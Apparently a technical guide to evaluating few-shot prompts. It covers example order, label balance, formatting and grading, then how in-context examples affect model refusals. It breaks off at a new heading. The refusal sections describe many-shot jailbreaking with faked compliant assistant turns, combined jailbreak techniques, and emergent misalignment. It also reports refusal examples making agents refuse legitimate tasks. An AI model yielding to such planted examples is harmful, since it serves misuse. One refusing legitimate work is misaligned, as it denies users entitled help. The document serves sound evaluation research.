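If the order of the examples changes scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, two equally good models, each run once with one order, will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in 20 because of order alone. Using the same order for both does not solve the problem, because an order that suits one model may not suit the other. Averaging each model's score over ten orders reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6 points.

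An evaluator also cannot find one good order and reuse it for every test. Li and colleagues found that the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average random order on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and the same was true in reverse. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that choosing better examples does not remove the sensitivity to order. It attributes this sensitivity to the way causal language models read text, with each token drawing only on earlier ones.

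Longer prompts reduce the effect of order but do not eliminate it. On Banking77, *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* still found differences of 2–3% between shuffles. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that grouping the examples by label lowered performance, so that arrangement is best avoided.

Benchmarks deal with this variation in different ways. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) fixes one list of examples for each dataset and number of shots, and reuses it for every model and method. Differences between models then can't come from the examples they were given, but the ranking might have been different with another list. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* uses ten fixed sets of examples for each number of shots and reports the mean and standard deviation. This design is better because it keeps the comparison fair and also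 shows how much the choice of examples matters. Part of the standard deviation comes from random sampling of the responses, and running an identical prompt several times helps show how much.

### Labels: balance and correctness

If most of the examples have the same label, the model may give that label more often. Suppose 70 of 100 test messages are about billing, and so are seven of the ten examples. A model that would otherwise score 60% could reach 70% by answering "billing" every time, while its accuracy on every other kind of message drops to zero. The evaluator can catch this by reporting accuracy for each label and counting how often the model gives each answer. Using equal numbers of examples per label avoids most of the problem, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* does so wherever possible.

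A one-shot prompt can't be balanced across labels because it contains only one example. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five open models with up to 9 billion weights on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The label of the single example significantly affected most models' scores, and an example in which the second sentence followed from the first worked best. A few examples that covered every label worked as well as larger sets, or better, though this varied by model and dataset.

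Researchers disagree about whether the labels in the examples have to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced them with random labels and found that accuracy fell by only 0–5 points, so most of the benefit had to come from something else, such as the format or the list of possible answers. In response, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported that the effect depends on the set-up, including model size and the wordiness of the template. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) then found that when examples were chosen for their similarity to the question, random labels lowered scores significantly on almost all datasets. This makes sense, because an example's correct label is a better clue to the right answer when the example resembles the question.

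Evaluators can check whether a model is learning from the match between questions and labels in its examples by running the test again with those labels shuffled. If the examples still improve the score, they were mainly showing the model how to answer. If the gain disappears, the model was learning from the match, and its few-shot score depends partly on information that a user might not supply.

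### Format and grading

Small details of layout can matter more than the choice of examples. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0% when a line break separated the examples and 33.7% when an ampersand did. The gap between the best and worst character was 23 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 29 for Gemma 2 9B and 16 for Llama 3.1 70B. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by changing the character.

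GPT-4o had the largest gap, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark. But its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow as more variants are tried, so it is a poor measure of how far off an ordinary test is likely to be.

Other format changes have similar effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tried 320 formats on 53 tasks with one example in the prompt. The median gap between the best and worst format was 17 points for Llama 2 70B and 6 for GPT-3.5. With five examples, Llama 2 70B still had gaps of at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks.

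Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from rigid grading rather than from changes in the model's ability to answer. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and graded the answers twice, once with conventional methods, such as matching the text or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and once with a language model that judged whether the meaning was right. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional grading and 0.5 with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

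A conventional grader can also give stable rankings. On MATH, where it recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, its rankings were about as stable as those from the language-model judge. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but not the separators that Su and colleagues studied, so their result does not show that the separator effect comes from grading. Individual answers can also vary between templates even when the average score is stable. When people checked Gemma 2's responses to 50 GPQA questions, the model was right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 for only 52% of the questions.

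Rigid grading can produce a false learning curve. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B worked solutions that ended in a particular pattern, then graded the same responses once by looking for the pattern and once by using a further prompt to extract the final number.

| Examples | Accuracy, pattern required | Invalid answers, pattern required | Accuracy, answer extracted by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
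| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

The examples only taught the model how to write down its answer. Its accuracy fell slightly, although its scores from the pattern-based grader suggested that it was learning mathematics. A single example with an explicit instruction about the format taught this nearly as well, and the model then scored 83.3% with the same grader.

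Grading can also put a zero-shot prompt at a disadvantage. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common graders for GSM8K take the last number in the response, but their zero-shot prompt told models to put the answer in a box. When they corrected the grader to read the box, zero-shot prompting then scored higher than every few-shot setting in that comparison.

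Before attributing a higher score to the examples, evaluators should read a sample of the answers marked wrong and report invalid answers separately. A line break is a sensible separator between examples, since it was among the best in tests by Su and colleagues. In the same tests, telling the model which separator the prompt uses raised average scores by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

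### Separating examples from reasoning: the HELM and DSPy study

Many few-shot prompts change several things at once, because the worked examples also show the model that it should reason before it answers. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts that allow these effects to be separated. It uses HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a testing framework with public leaderboards, and DSPy, a programming framework that can search for better prompts automatically.

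They tested six models on seven benchmarks. Three were general: GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The others were medical, covering calculations from patient notes (MedCalc-Bench), errors in clinical text (Medec) and examination questions (HeadQA and MedBullets). Each model answered between 308 and 1,000 questions per benchmark under five prompting methods:

- The HELM baseline is a zero-shot prompt that does not ask for reasoning.
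- Zero-Shot Predict puts the same instruction into DSPy's template.
- Zero-Shot CoT also asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- BFRS adds examples. It runs the model on training questions, keeps responses that score well, and tries random sets of them on separate validation questions.
- MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of examples and instructions, using a language model to write the instructions.

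BFRS and MIPROv2 could use at most three examples per module, which is one step of a DSPy program. Neither used the test questions during the search. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, and the last column gives the mean of the six models. The 95% interval for each model's score is a little over 3 points either way.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Mean |
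|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 57.2% | 47.8% | 60.5% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 65.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 66.2% |
| BFRS | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 73.1% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 66.2% |

With the best prompt for each model, accuracy averaged 6 points above the HELM baseline, but almost none of that gain came from examples. DSPy's template raised the mean from 60.5% to 61.4%, and asking for reasoning (Zero-Shot CoT) raised it to 66.2%. The two methods that add examples averaged 66.3%, although they lengthened each prompt by more than 1,700 tokens, compared with 164 for Zero-Shot CoT.

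The gains for individual models fit this explanation. Qwen3 4B improved by 12.6 points, 11.2 of which came without any examples. o3 Mini, which reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, gained only 2.3 points, and its best result came from Zero-Shot Predict, which has neither examples nor a request for reasoning. Aali and colleagues also ran a separate check on MedCalc-Bench, in which they kept the instructions and examples the same and only switched reasoning on or off. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average rose from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%.

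The template's average effect is small, but it changed some scores substantially in both directions. The template alone raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on GPQA from 40.4% to 55.8% and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GSM8K from 84.0% to 77.3%. Some of the baseline scores came from HELM's public leaderboard rather than new runs, so a few of these differences might have other causes.

With each model's best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some changes were within the margin of error, as on MMLU-Pro, where o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points at baseline and trailed by 2.2 with the best prompts. Others were larger. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared, and on GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 ahead. Qwen3 4B trailed Llama 3.3 70B by 20 points on MMLU-Pro at baseline but by only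 2 once both reasoned step by step, so anyone choosing between them from the baseline scores would have greatly overestimated the difference.

Automatic search can also make a prompt worse. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score to 56.5%, compared with 64.7% at baseline and 68.5% with Zero-Shot CoT. MMLU-Pro had only 35 validation questions, so an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 8 points, and a search that compares 13 candidates may pick one that scored well by chance. BFRS kept the score at 68.5% with the same 35 questions, so MIPROv2's rewritten instructions may also have contributed to the drop.

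Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so their intervals do not include variation between searches. They tested at most three examples per module, mostly on multiple-choice questions and short problems, so the results provide little evidence about many-shot prompts or tasks with unfamiliar labels. Optimised prompts did help Qwen3 4B on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where it scored 78.8% with MIPROv2 and 75.3% with Zero-Shot CoT.

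### When examples lower the score

Including worked solutions in the prompt was once the standard way to get a model to reason, but many newer models reason without them, and adding examples can lower their scores. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when the prompt contained only the problem, and at most 74.2% when it also contained examples from the dataset.

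Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style. Mathstral's results support this. It scored up to 85.5% with examples it had written itself, close to the 86.1% it reached when asked to think step by step without examples. They also say that Qwen2.5 7B scored at most 83.4% with the dataset's examples and 88.6% without, but their results include a score of 87.6% with four examples and the more flexible grading. That score puts Qwen2.5's loss at about 1 point rather than 5.

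Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice. For recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, almost none beat zero-shot prompting by more than chance variation. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference, which suggests that the examples mostly did not affect these models' answers. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still improved markedly with examples, which explains why earlier research found examples so useful.

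The largest losses appear in models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, giving them high-quality solutions to problems that closely resembled each test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

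Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to two causes. Models sometimes treated a similar problem as the same problem and copied steps that did not apply, and sometimes failed to carry over a strategy that would have helped. Letting a model reason with the example in view, then hiding the example before the final answer, recovered part of the loss. Wang and colleagues also had models compare the two problems and extract the useful idea before solving the new one without the example. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%, so examples can contain useful information that models fail to use in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

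They also report that DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without examples because few-shot prompts might worsen their performance, and that OpenAI advises against prompting its o-series models to reason step by step.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about deliberately altered versions of the real world, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when given examples, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed almost perfect. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions. Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 points and GPT-4o's by 16, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7. The scores of strong models mostly changed little. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) disagrees with Wang and colleagues, arguing that in-context learning improves reasoning models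 and reduces overthinking.

None of these studies covers the flagship models of 2026, and much of the evidence that examples can lower scores comes from small models solving mathematics problems. This evidence is a good reason to include a zero-shot run in every test, but not to assume that examples will lower a particular new model's score.

### When to add examples and when to stop

Add examples if they can tell the model something that a clear instruction can't, and stop when doubling their number no longer raises the development score by more than the variation between sets of examples. In practice:

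1. Run the zero-shot baseline on the development set and read the wrong answers. If the format is the problem, correct the instruction or the grader before trying examples.
2. Add examples if the model still misunderstands the task, if the labels follow conventions it can't guess, or if it is a base model or a small or old one. With a reasoning model on mathematics or science questions, expect little and keep the zero-shot result for comparison.
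3. Start with a few random examples that cover the labels evenly. Use several sets and orders, and average the results.
4. Double the number while the average keeps rising clearly. Go back to the smaller number if accuracy falls or invalid answers become more common.
5. Choose between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the development set, then run the chosen one on the test set.

With a small development set, only a fairly large gain is clear evidence that a new prompt is better. If the prompt changes the result on 10% of 250 development questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of less than 4 points could easily be chance. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same confidence would take about 1,000 questions.

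When testing for the most a model can do, it is risky to stop adding examples when the score first levels off, because some learning curves stay flat for dozens of examples before they climb. It is worth doing one more run with as many examples as the budget and the model's usable context allow. If that run scores no better, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and it is better to try other ways of drawing out the ability.

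## Measuring how examples change refusal

An evaluator measures how in-context examples affect refusal by sending a model the same requests after different numbers of examples and counting the refusals. The result is easy to misread because a long prompt can weaken refusals whatever it contains, and a small sample can miss behaviour that occurs one time in 50.

### Many-shot jailbreaking in the models of 2023

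Anil and colleagues carried out the founding experiments, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They put up to 256 question–answer pairs in front of a new question, and in every pair the assistant behaved in a way that developers train models to avoid. A helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones, wrote much of the material. There were three kinds of test:

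- The malicious-use test consists of requests that break developers' usage policies, such as requests for help with disinformation.
- The personality test asks yes/no questions that probe traits such as psychopathy and narcissism.
- The insult test uses 568 harmless questions. In the examples, the assistant answers questions like these with insults.

In the malicious-use test, Claude 2.0 classified each response as a refusal or as harmful, using about 12 hand-labelled examples in its prompt. The grader itself therefore relied on in-context learning. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. The table shows the share of its own responses that Claude 2.0 classified as harmful.

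| Examples | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

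An evaluator who stopped at 16 examples would have seen almost no change in three of the four categories. Anil and colleagues found no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each seems to come from 256 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way for percentages near 50%. The last increase for discrimination is within that margin, so that curve may have been levelling off, but the last increase for deception is much too large to be chance.

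The number of examples needed for the technique to work on Claude 2.0 depended heavily on the behaviour. On the insult test, the technique's success rate passed 50% at around eight examples and 90% at 256. On requests for violent or hateful content, it was still below 40% at 205. Anil and colleagues summarise the results by saying that the technique does not work at all with five examples and works consistently with 256, which is roughly right only as an average.

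The study also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers. On the personality test, each answer is only a word or so, so the NLL and the sampled rate measure nearly the same thing. On long answers, they can differ greatly. For questions about regulated goods, the average NLL was around 500 with up to a few dozen examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷ for that exact text. Yet with 32 examples, the model gave some harmful answer to 12% of these questions.

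"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes/no psychopathy questions. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give the psychopathic answer nearly 100% of the time. Because the questions were yes/no, the results don't show how many examples the models other than Claude 2.0 would need before they wrote out harmful instructions. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learn faster from a prompt and needed fewer examples. Fewer may also be enough when the examples are combined with other attacks.

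A separate part of the team repeated the experiment on Claude 2.0, using its own code and HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The conclusions held, and many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than the other techniques in that benchmark. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication, which seems fair because the code and requests were different but the researchers were on the same team.

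### Tests of models from 2026

All five of those models date from 2023, and developers have had years to respond. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* on independent tests that the research organisation FAR.AI ran on seven newer models in June and July 2026. They collected 67 techniques for overcoming refusals. One of these, inserting invented turns in which the assistant has already complied, is few-shot jailbreaking under another name. They tested 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

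A combination counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The random search found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's set contained 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

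These results show that refusals in 2026 were much more robust in some flagship models than in others, but they are much less informative about examples. The headline totals combine planted examples with dozens of other techniques, and where Timm and colleagues break the results down by technique, they label the techniques with numbers instead of names as a sensible precaution. A reader therefore can't tell how much the planted examples contributed, or whether more of them would have contributed more. Models may also have complied with many requests even where the count of universal combinations was zero, because a combination that worked on 60% of the requests would not qualify.

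Three details of these tests matter for measuring a refusal curve on a current model. First, results differed by subject. Grok 4.5 had no universal combinations in biology, where its predecessor had ten, but it had at least as many as its predecessor in the other areas. An average over subjects would have hidden this difference. Second, models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, so a report should state the setting used. Third, the tests went through the companies' own interfaces, where separate filters may block a request or a response. They therefore measured refusal by the whole service, and the model might behave differently without the filters.

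### When the examples and the request differ in topic

A model might comply because the examples contain something close to the answer, or because they show an assistant that complies with anything. Anil and colleagues tested this by pairing requests about deception with examples on other topics. Examples from every other category of malicious use produced harmful responses as often as examples about deception did, but examples about discrimination alone failed to produce them.

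This suggests that a general pattern of compliance carries over, and that the model needs varied examples to pick it up. Under the earlier Bayesian account, narrow examples are good evidence that the assistant writes discriminatory text but poor evidence that it answers everything. Deception, however, gave the most favourable result. In most other categories, a mismatch lowered the rate, though it still rose with the number of examples. An evaluator who uses examples from a single topic can therefore underestimate how far refusals weaken on other topics.

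More worryingly, narrow examples may make a model behave badly in general, including on questions that nobody would refuse. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment when it results from fine-tuning. Models trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can also cause broad misbehaviour, without any change to the weights.

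The best measurements of how far such an effect might spread concern fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. They then asked the models 822 questions from real users, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way. For each question, they measured how far its activations in the original model lay from the average for the training questions. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that average, with a mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07.

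The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works, because it uses harmfulness scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and comes from the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest. The language model's scores also correlated only moderately with people's scores (0.60 on 200 responses). But other evidence supports the main claim that the damage is greatest near the training data. Rewriting the same bad advice as computer code, or the insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

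They also looked at models prompted to adopt an evil persona, and found no relation between harmfulness and distance. If that holds generally, fine-tuning results are a poor guide to what a prompt will do, and evaluators have to test for broad effects of examples directly. In a suitable test, evaluators give the model bad examples from one narrow field, ask it ordinary questions on many subjects, and repeat the questions after correct examples from the same field. The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Li, Dai and colleagues note that the original test of emergent misalignment had only eight, and they deliberately picked questions that leave room for a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers to such questions does not estimate how often ordinary users would see them.

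### Length or examples?

A prompt with 256 examples is also very long, and the length alone might weaken refusals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples in models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, with each set filling a window of 128,000 tokens. The harmful response rate mostly followed the length of the prompt, and the number of examples only affected the point at which the rate began to fall.

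The rate fell, which the power law would not predict. In prompts that also contained a malicious instruction, it typically rose at first, then dropped, then rose again near the maximum length. A test at only one or two lengths could easily have measured the rate in the dip.

Kim and colleagues next replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose, and meaningless filler text. In the Llama models, harmless examples led to harmful responses at least as often as harmful examples did. Prose and filler were often at least as effective too. They conclude that length is the main factor and that the content of the examples hardly matters.

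The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Every prompt in these comparisons also included a malicious instruction, so each was an attack even without the examples or filler. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted, and the main exception was that they resisted less near the maximum length. The results are good evidence that length can help an existing attack succeed, but they don't show that length explains the curve for Claude 2.0, where the standard prompts consisted of examples with no malicious instruction.

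Kim and colleagues also found one model in which the content of the examples clearly mattered. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful responses after harmful examples and stayed robust after harmless ones, as expected from in-context learning. The instruction-tuned version showed the opposite pattern. Its training may have made it resistant to harmful examples in particular, without preparing it for long prompts in general.

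They also disagree with Anil and colleagues about the value of variety, finding that sets of examples on a single topic worked about as well as a mixed set. They suggest the difference may come from the data, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples. The malicious instruction seems at least as likely a cause, because varied examples can add little if the instruction already specifies how the model should behave.

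The evidence is also noisy because each rate is based on only 50 requests. A measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Shuffling the examples five times averages out the effect of their order, but every shuffle used the same 50 requests.

*LongSafety* (2025) separates the effect of length from that of examples better because its prompts contain documents instead of examples of compliance. For 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of context, it tests the same instruction with shorter and longer portions of that context. The share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the context grew. Other models did not show this steady decline, and *LongSafety* suggests that the relevance of the text may affect them more than its length does. The experiment can't confirm this because the shortest contexts contained the passages most relevant to the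 request, so relevance and length changed together. Keeping those passages fixed and adding irrelevant text would separate the two effects.

Length therefore weakens refusals in at least some models, but the amount varies between model families, so evaluators can't subtract a standard correction. To attribute a change to the examples, an evaluator has to measure the effect of length on the same model with the same requests.

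### Designing a refusal curve

A refusal curve shows the share of requests a model refuses, or the share it answers harmfully, at several numbers of examples. These numbers should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, because the change may come after a few examples or only after many. If the curve changes direction, adding points in between is worthwhile.

The requests should be the same at every number of examples. Anil and colleagues did this for their sampled rates, and also included the shorter sets of examples in the longer ones, so that differences between counts depend less on which examples were drawn. As in a capability test, the evaluator should then repeat the whole curve with several sets of examples in several orders. The examples do not have to be dangerous. The insult test produces a clear curve from harmless questions and rude answers,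 so it is a good first test of the method.

Kim and colleagues kept only requests that their models refused in a trial run without examples. This removes ambiguous requests, but a single refusal does not show that a model always refuses. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the request has a 90% chance of being kept, and the model will still comply with it 10% of the time afterwards. The zero-example point on the curve must therefore come from a new run after the selection.

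To find out why the rate changes, the evaluator needs two controls at each count, both with about the same number of tokens as the main prompt:

- The harmless-example control has the same number of examples in the same layout, but the questions are ordinary ones that the assistant answers normally.
- The length-matched control has ordinary text in place of the examples.

The invented results below show how to read them. Each row is based on 200 requests, and the last three prompts are equally long.

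| Prompt | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1% |
| Ordinary text, then the request | 5% |
| 64 harmless examples, then the request | 8% |
| 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then the request | 45% |

Length accounts for about 4 points of the increase. The 3-point difference between ordinary text and harmless examples could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.5 points. The remaining 37 points come from what the assistant does in the examples. If the harmless examples had produced 40%, we would conclude instead that most of the effect came from a long run of answered questions and that harmful content added little.

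An evaluator should also decide in advance whether to test the model alone or the whole service, including its filters. If a filter blocks the prompt because it is long or contains harmful text, the curve will stay flat regardless of how the model would have responded. The evaluator can detect this by recording blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals.

### Grading the responses

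A response that is not a refusal is not necessarily harmful. Long prompts can confuse a model, and it may reply with something irrelevant, continue the examples, or give safe general advice. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate work from the benchmark above, sorts answers into four kinds: irrelevant to the question, harmful without any warning, harmful with some explanation of the harm, and safe (which includes refusals). For a refusal curve, it helps to separate refusals from other safe answers, because a model that moves from refusing to giving safe advice has changed its behaviour without becoming more dangerous.

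Timm and colleagues used a stricter grader than Anil and colleagues did. It automatically checked whether the response complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three checks to count as a success. The third check is the most useful addition, because a model can sound willing and still provide nothing of substance. A curve based on all three checks depends on ability as well as the willingness measured by the first, so the evaluator should record the scores separately.

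They checked this grader against 600 responses labelled by people, with these results:

- It agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the responses.
- It wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes.
- It missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology.

A grader with these error rates distorts low and high rates in opposite directions. If *p* is the true rate, *f* the share of false alarms and *m* the share of missed successes, the measured rate is

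p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With *f* = 2.3% and *m* = 23.6%, a model that never complies will appear to comply 2.3% of the time, and one that complies 50% of the time will score 39%. The corrected rate is (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*), so a measured 30% becomes about 37%.

These error rates should not be carried over to another test. For two of the models, which supplied 400 of the 600 responses, Timm and colleagues balanced the sample between responses the grader had marked as successes and those it had not. In a real test with mostly refusals, the grader may miss a larger share of successes. The raters were experienced testers but not experts in chemistry or biology, so their labels show whether a response was specific and actionable, not whether it was correct.

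The check should cover every part of the curve. A grader that works well on short prompts may do worse on the unusual responses a model produces after 200 examples, and if its errors become more common as the count rises, they will change the shape of the curve. Reading 50 responses at each count, including some the grader marked as refusals, is usually enough to notice a serious problem. The grader should be given only the request and the response, because the examples may influence its judgement too.

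### Error bars and zero results

Refusal tests often produce no harmful responses, but the true rate of harmful responses may still be above 0%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no harmful response in 50 independent trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same level takes about 300 trials without a harmful response, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

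The Wilson interval is a good choice for results above zero, and Timm and colleagues use it for their totals. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it doesn't shrink to zero width when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. For 0 out of 50, its upper end is about 7%, slightly higher than the figure above because it is two-sided.

Both calculations assume independent trials. A model that complies with a request once is more likely to comply with it again, so five responses to each of 50 requests give less information than one response to each of 250 requests. The simplest remedy is to calculate a rate for each request and work out the margin of error from the variation between requests. Adding new requests usually narrows that margin more than collecting the same number of extra responses to existing ones.

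If the same requests are used throughout, comparisons between different numbers of examples are more precise than the separate error bars suggest. Suppose that going from 16 to 64 examples changes the outcome on 20 of 200 requests, all from refusal to compliance. The compliance rate rises by only 10 percentage points, but chance alone would almost never produce 20 changes all in the same direction.

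A measured rate of zero also applies only to the conditions tested. If Claude 2.0 gave no harmful responses to 256 requests for violent content with 16 examples in the prompt, its true rate under that condition was probably below 1.2%. With 64 examples, the measured rate was nearly 14%.

### Examples that cause too many refusals

Examples in which the assistant repeatedly refuses may also lead a model to refuse requests that it would normally handle. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, in which a model declines to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its illustrations is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

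*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often seven open models refused legitimate agent tasks after up to 20 examples of refusal. Agents are models that act through software tools. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each model refused.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
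| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The effect of examples on refusal varies widely between models. For the two Llama models, most of the increase came within the first five examples. Gemma 4 4B had the highest refusal rate at 20 examples, but it refused almost 16% of the tasks with no examples, so the examples added only 5 percentage points. Without the zero-example column, it would look like the model that examples affect most.

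A refusal curve should therefore include ordinary requests, and some borderline ones like the shopkeeper's, alongside the harmful ones. If the model refuses more of everything as the prompt grows, a low rate of harmful responses is little evidence of how well it distinguishes between requests. The evaluator can plot the refusal rates for harmful requests and for the others against the number of examples and see whether they move together.

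The same effect can spoil a test by accident. If an evaluator sends 50 harmful requests in a single conversation, each refusal becomes an example for the next request, and the model may refuse later requests that it would have answered at the start. Early compliance could have the opposite effect. Each request should start a new conversation containing only the examples the evaluator chose.

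## Judging whether a defence holds as examples increase

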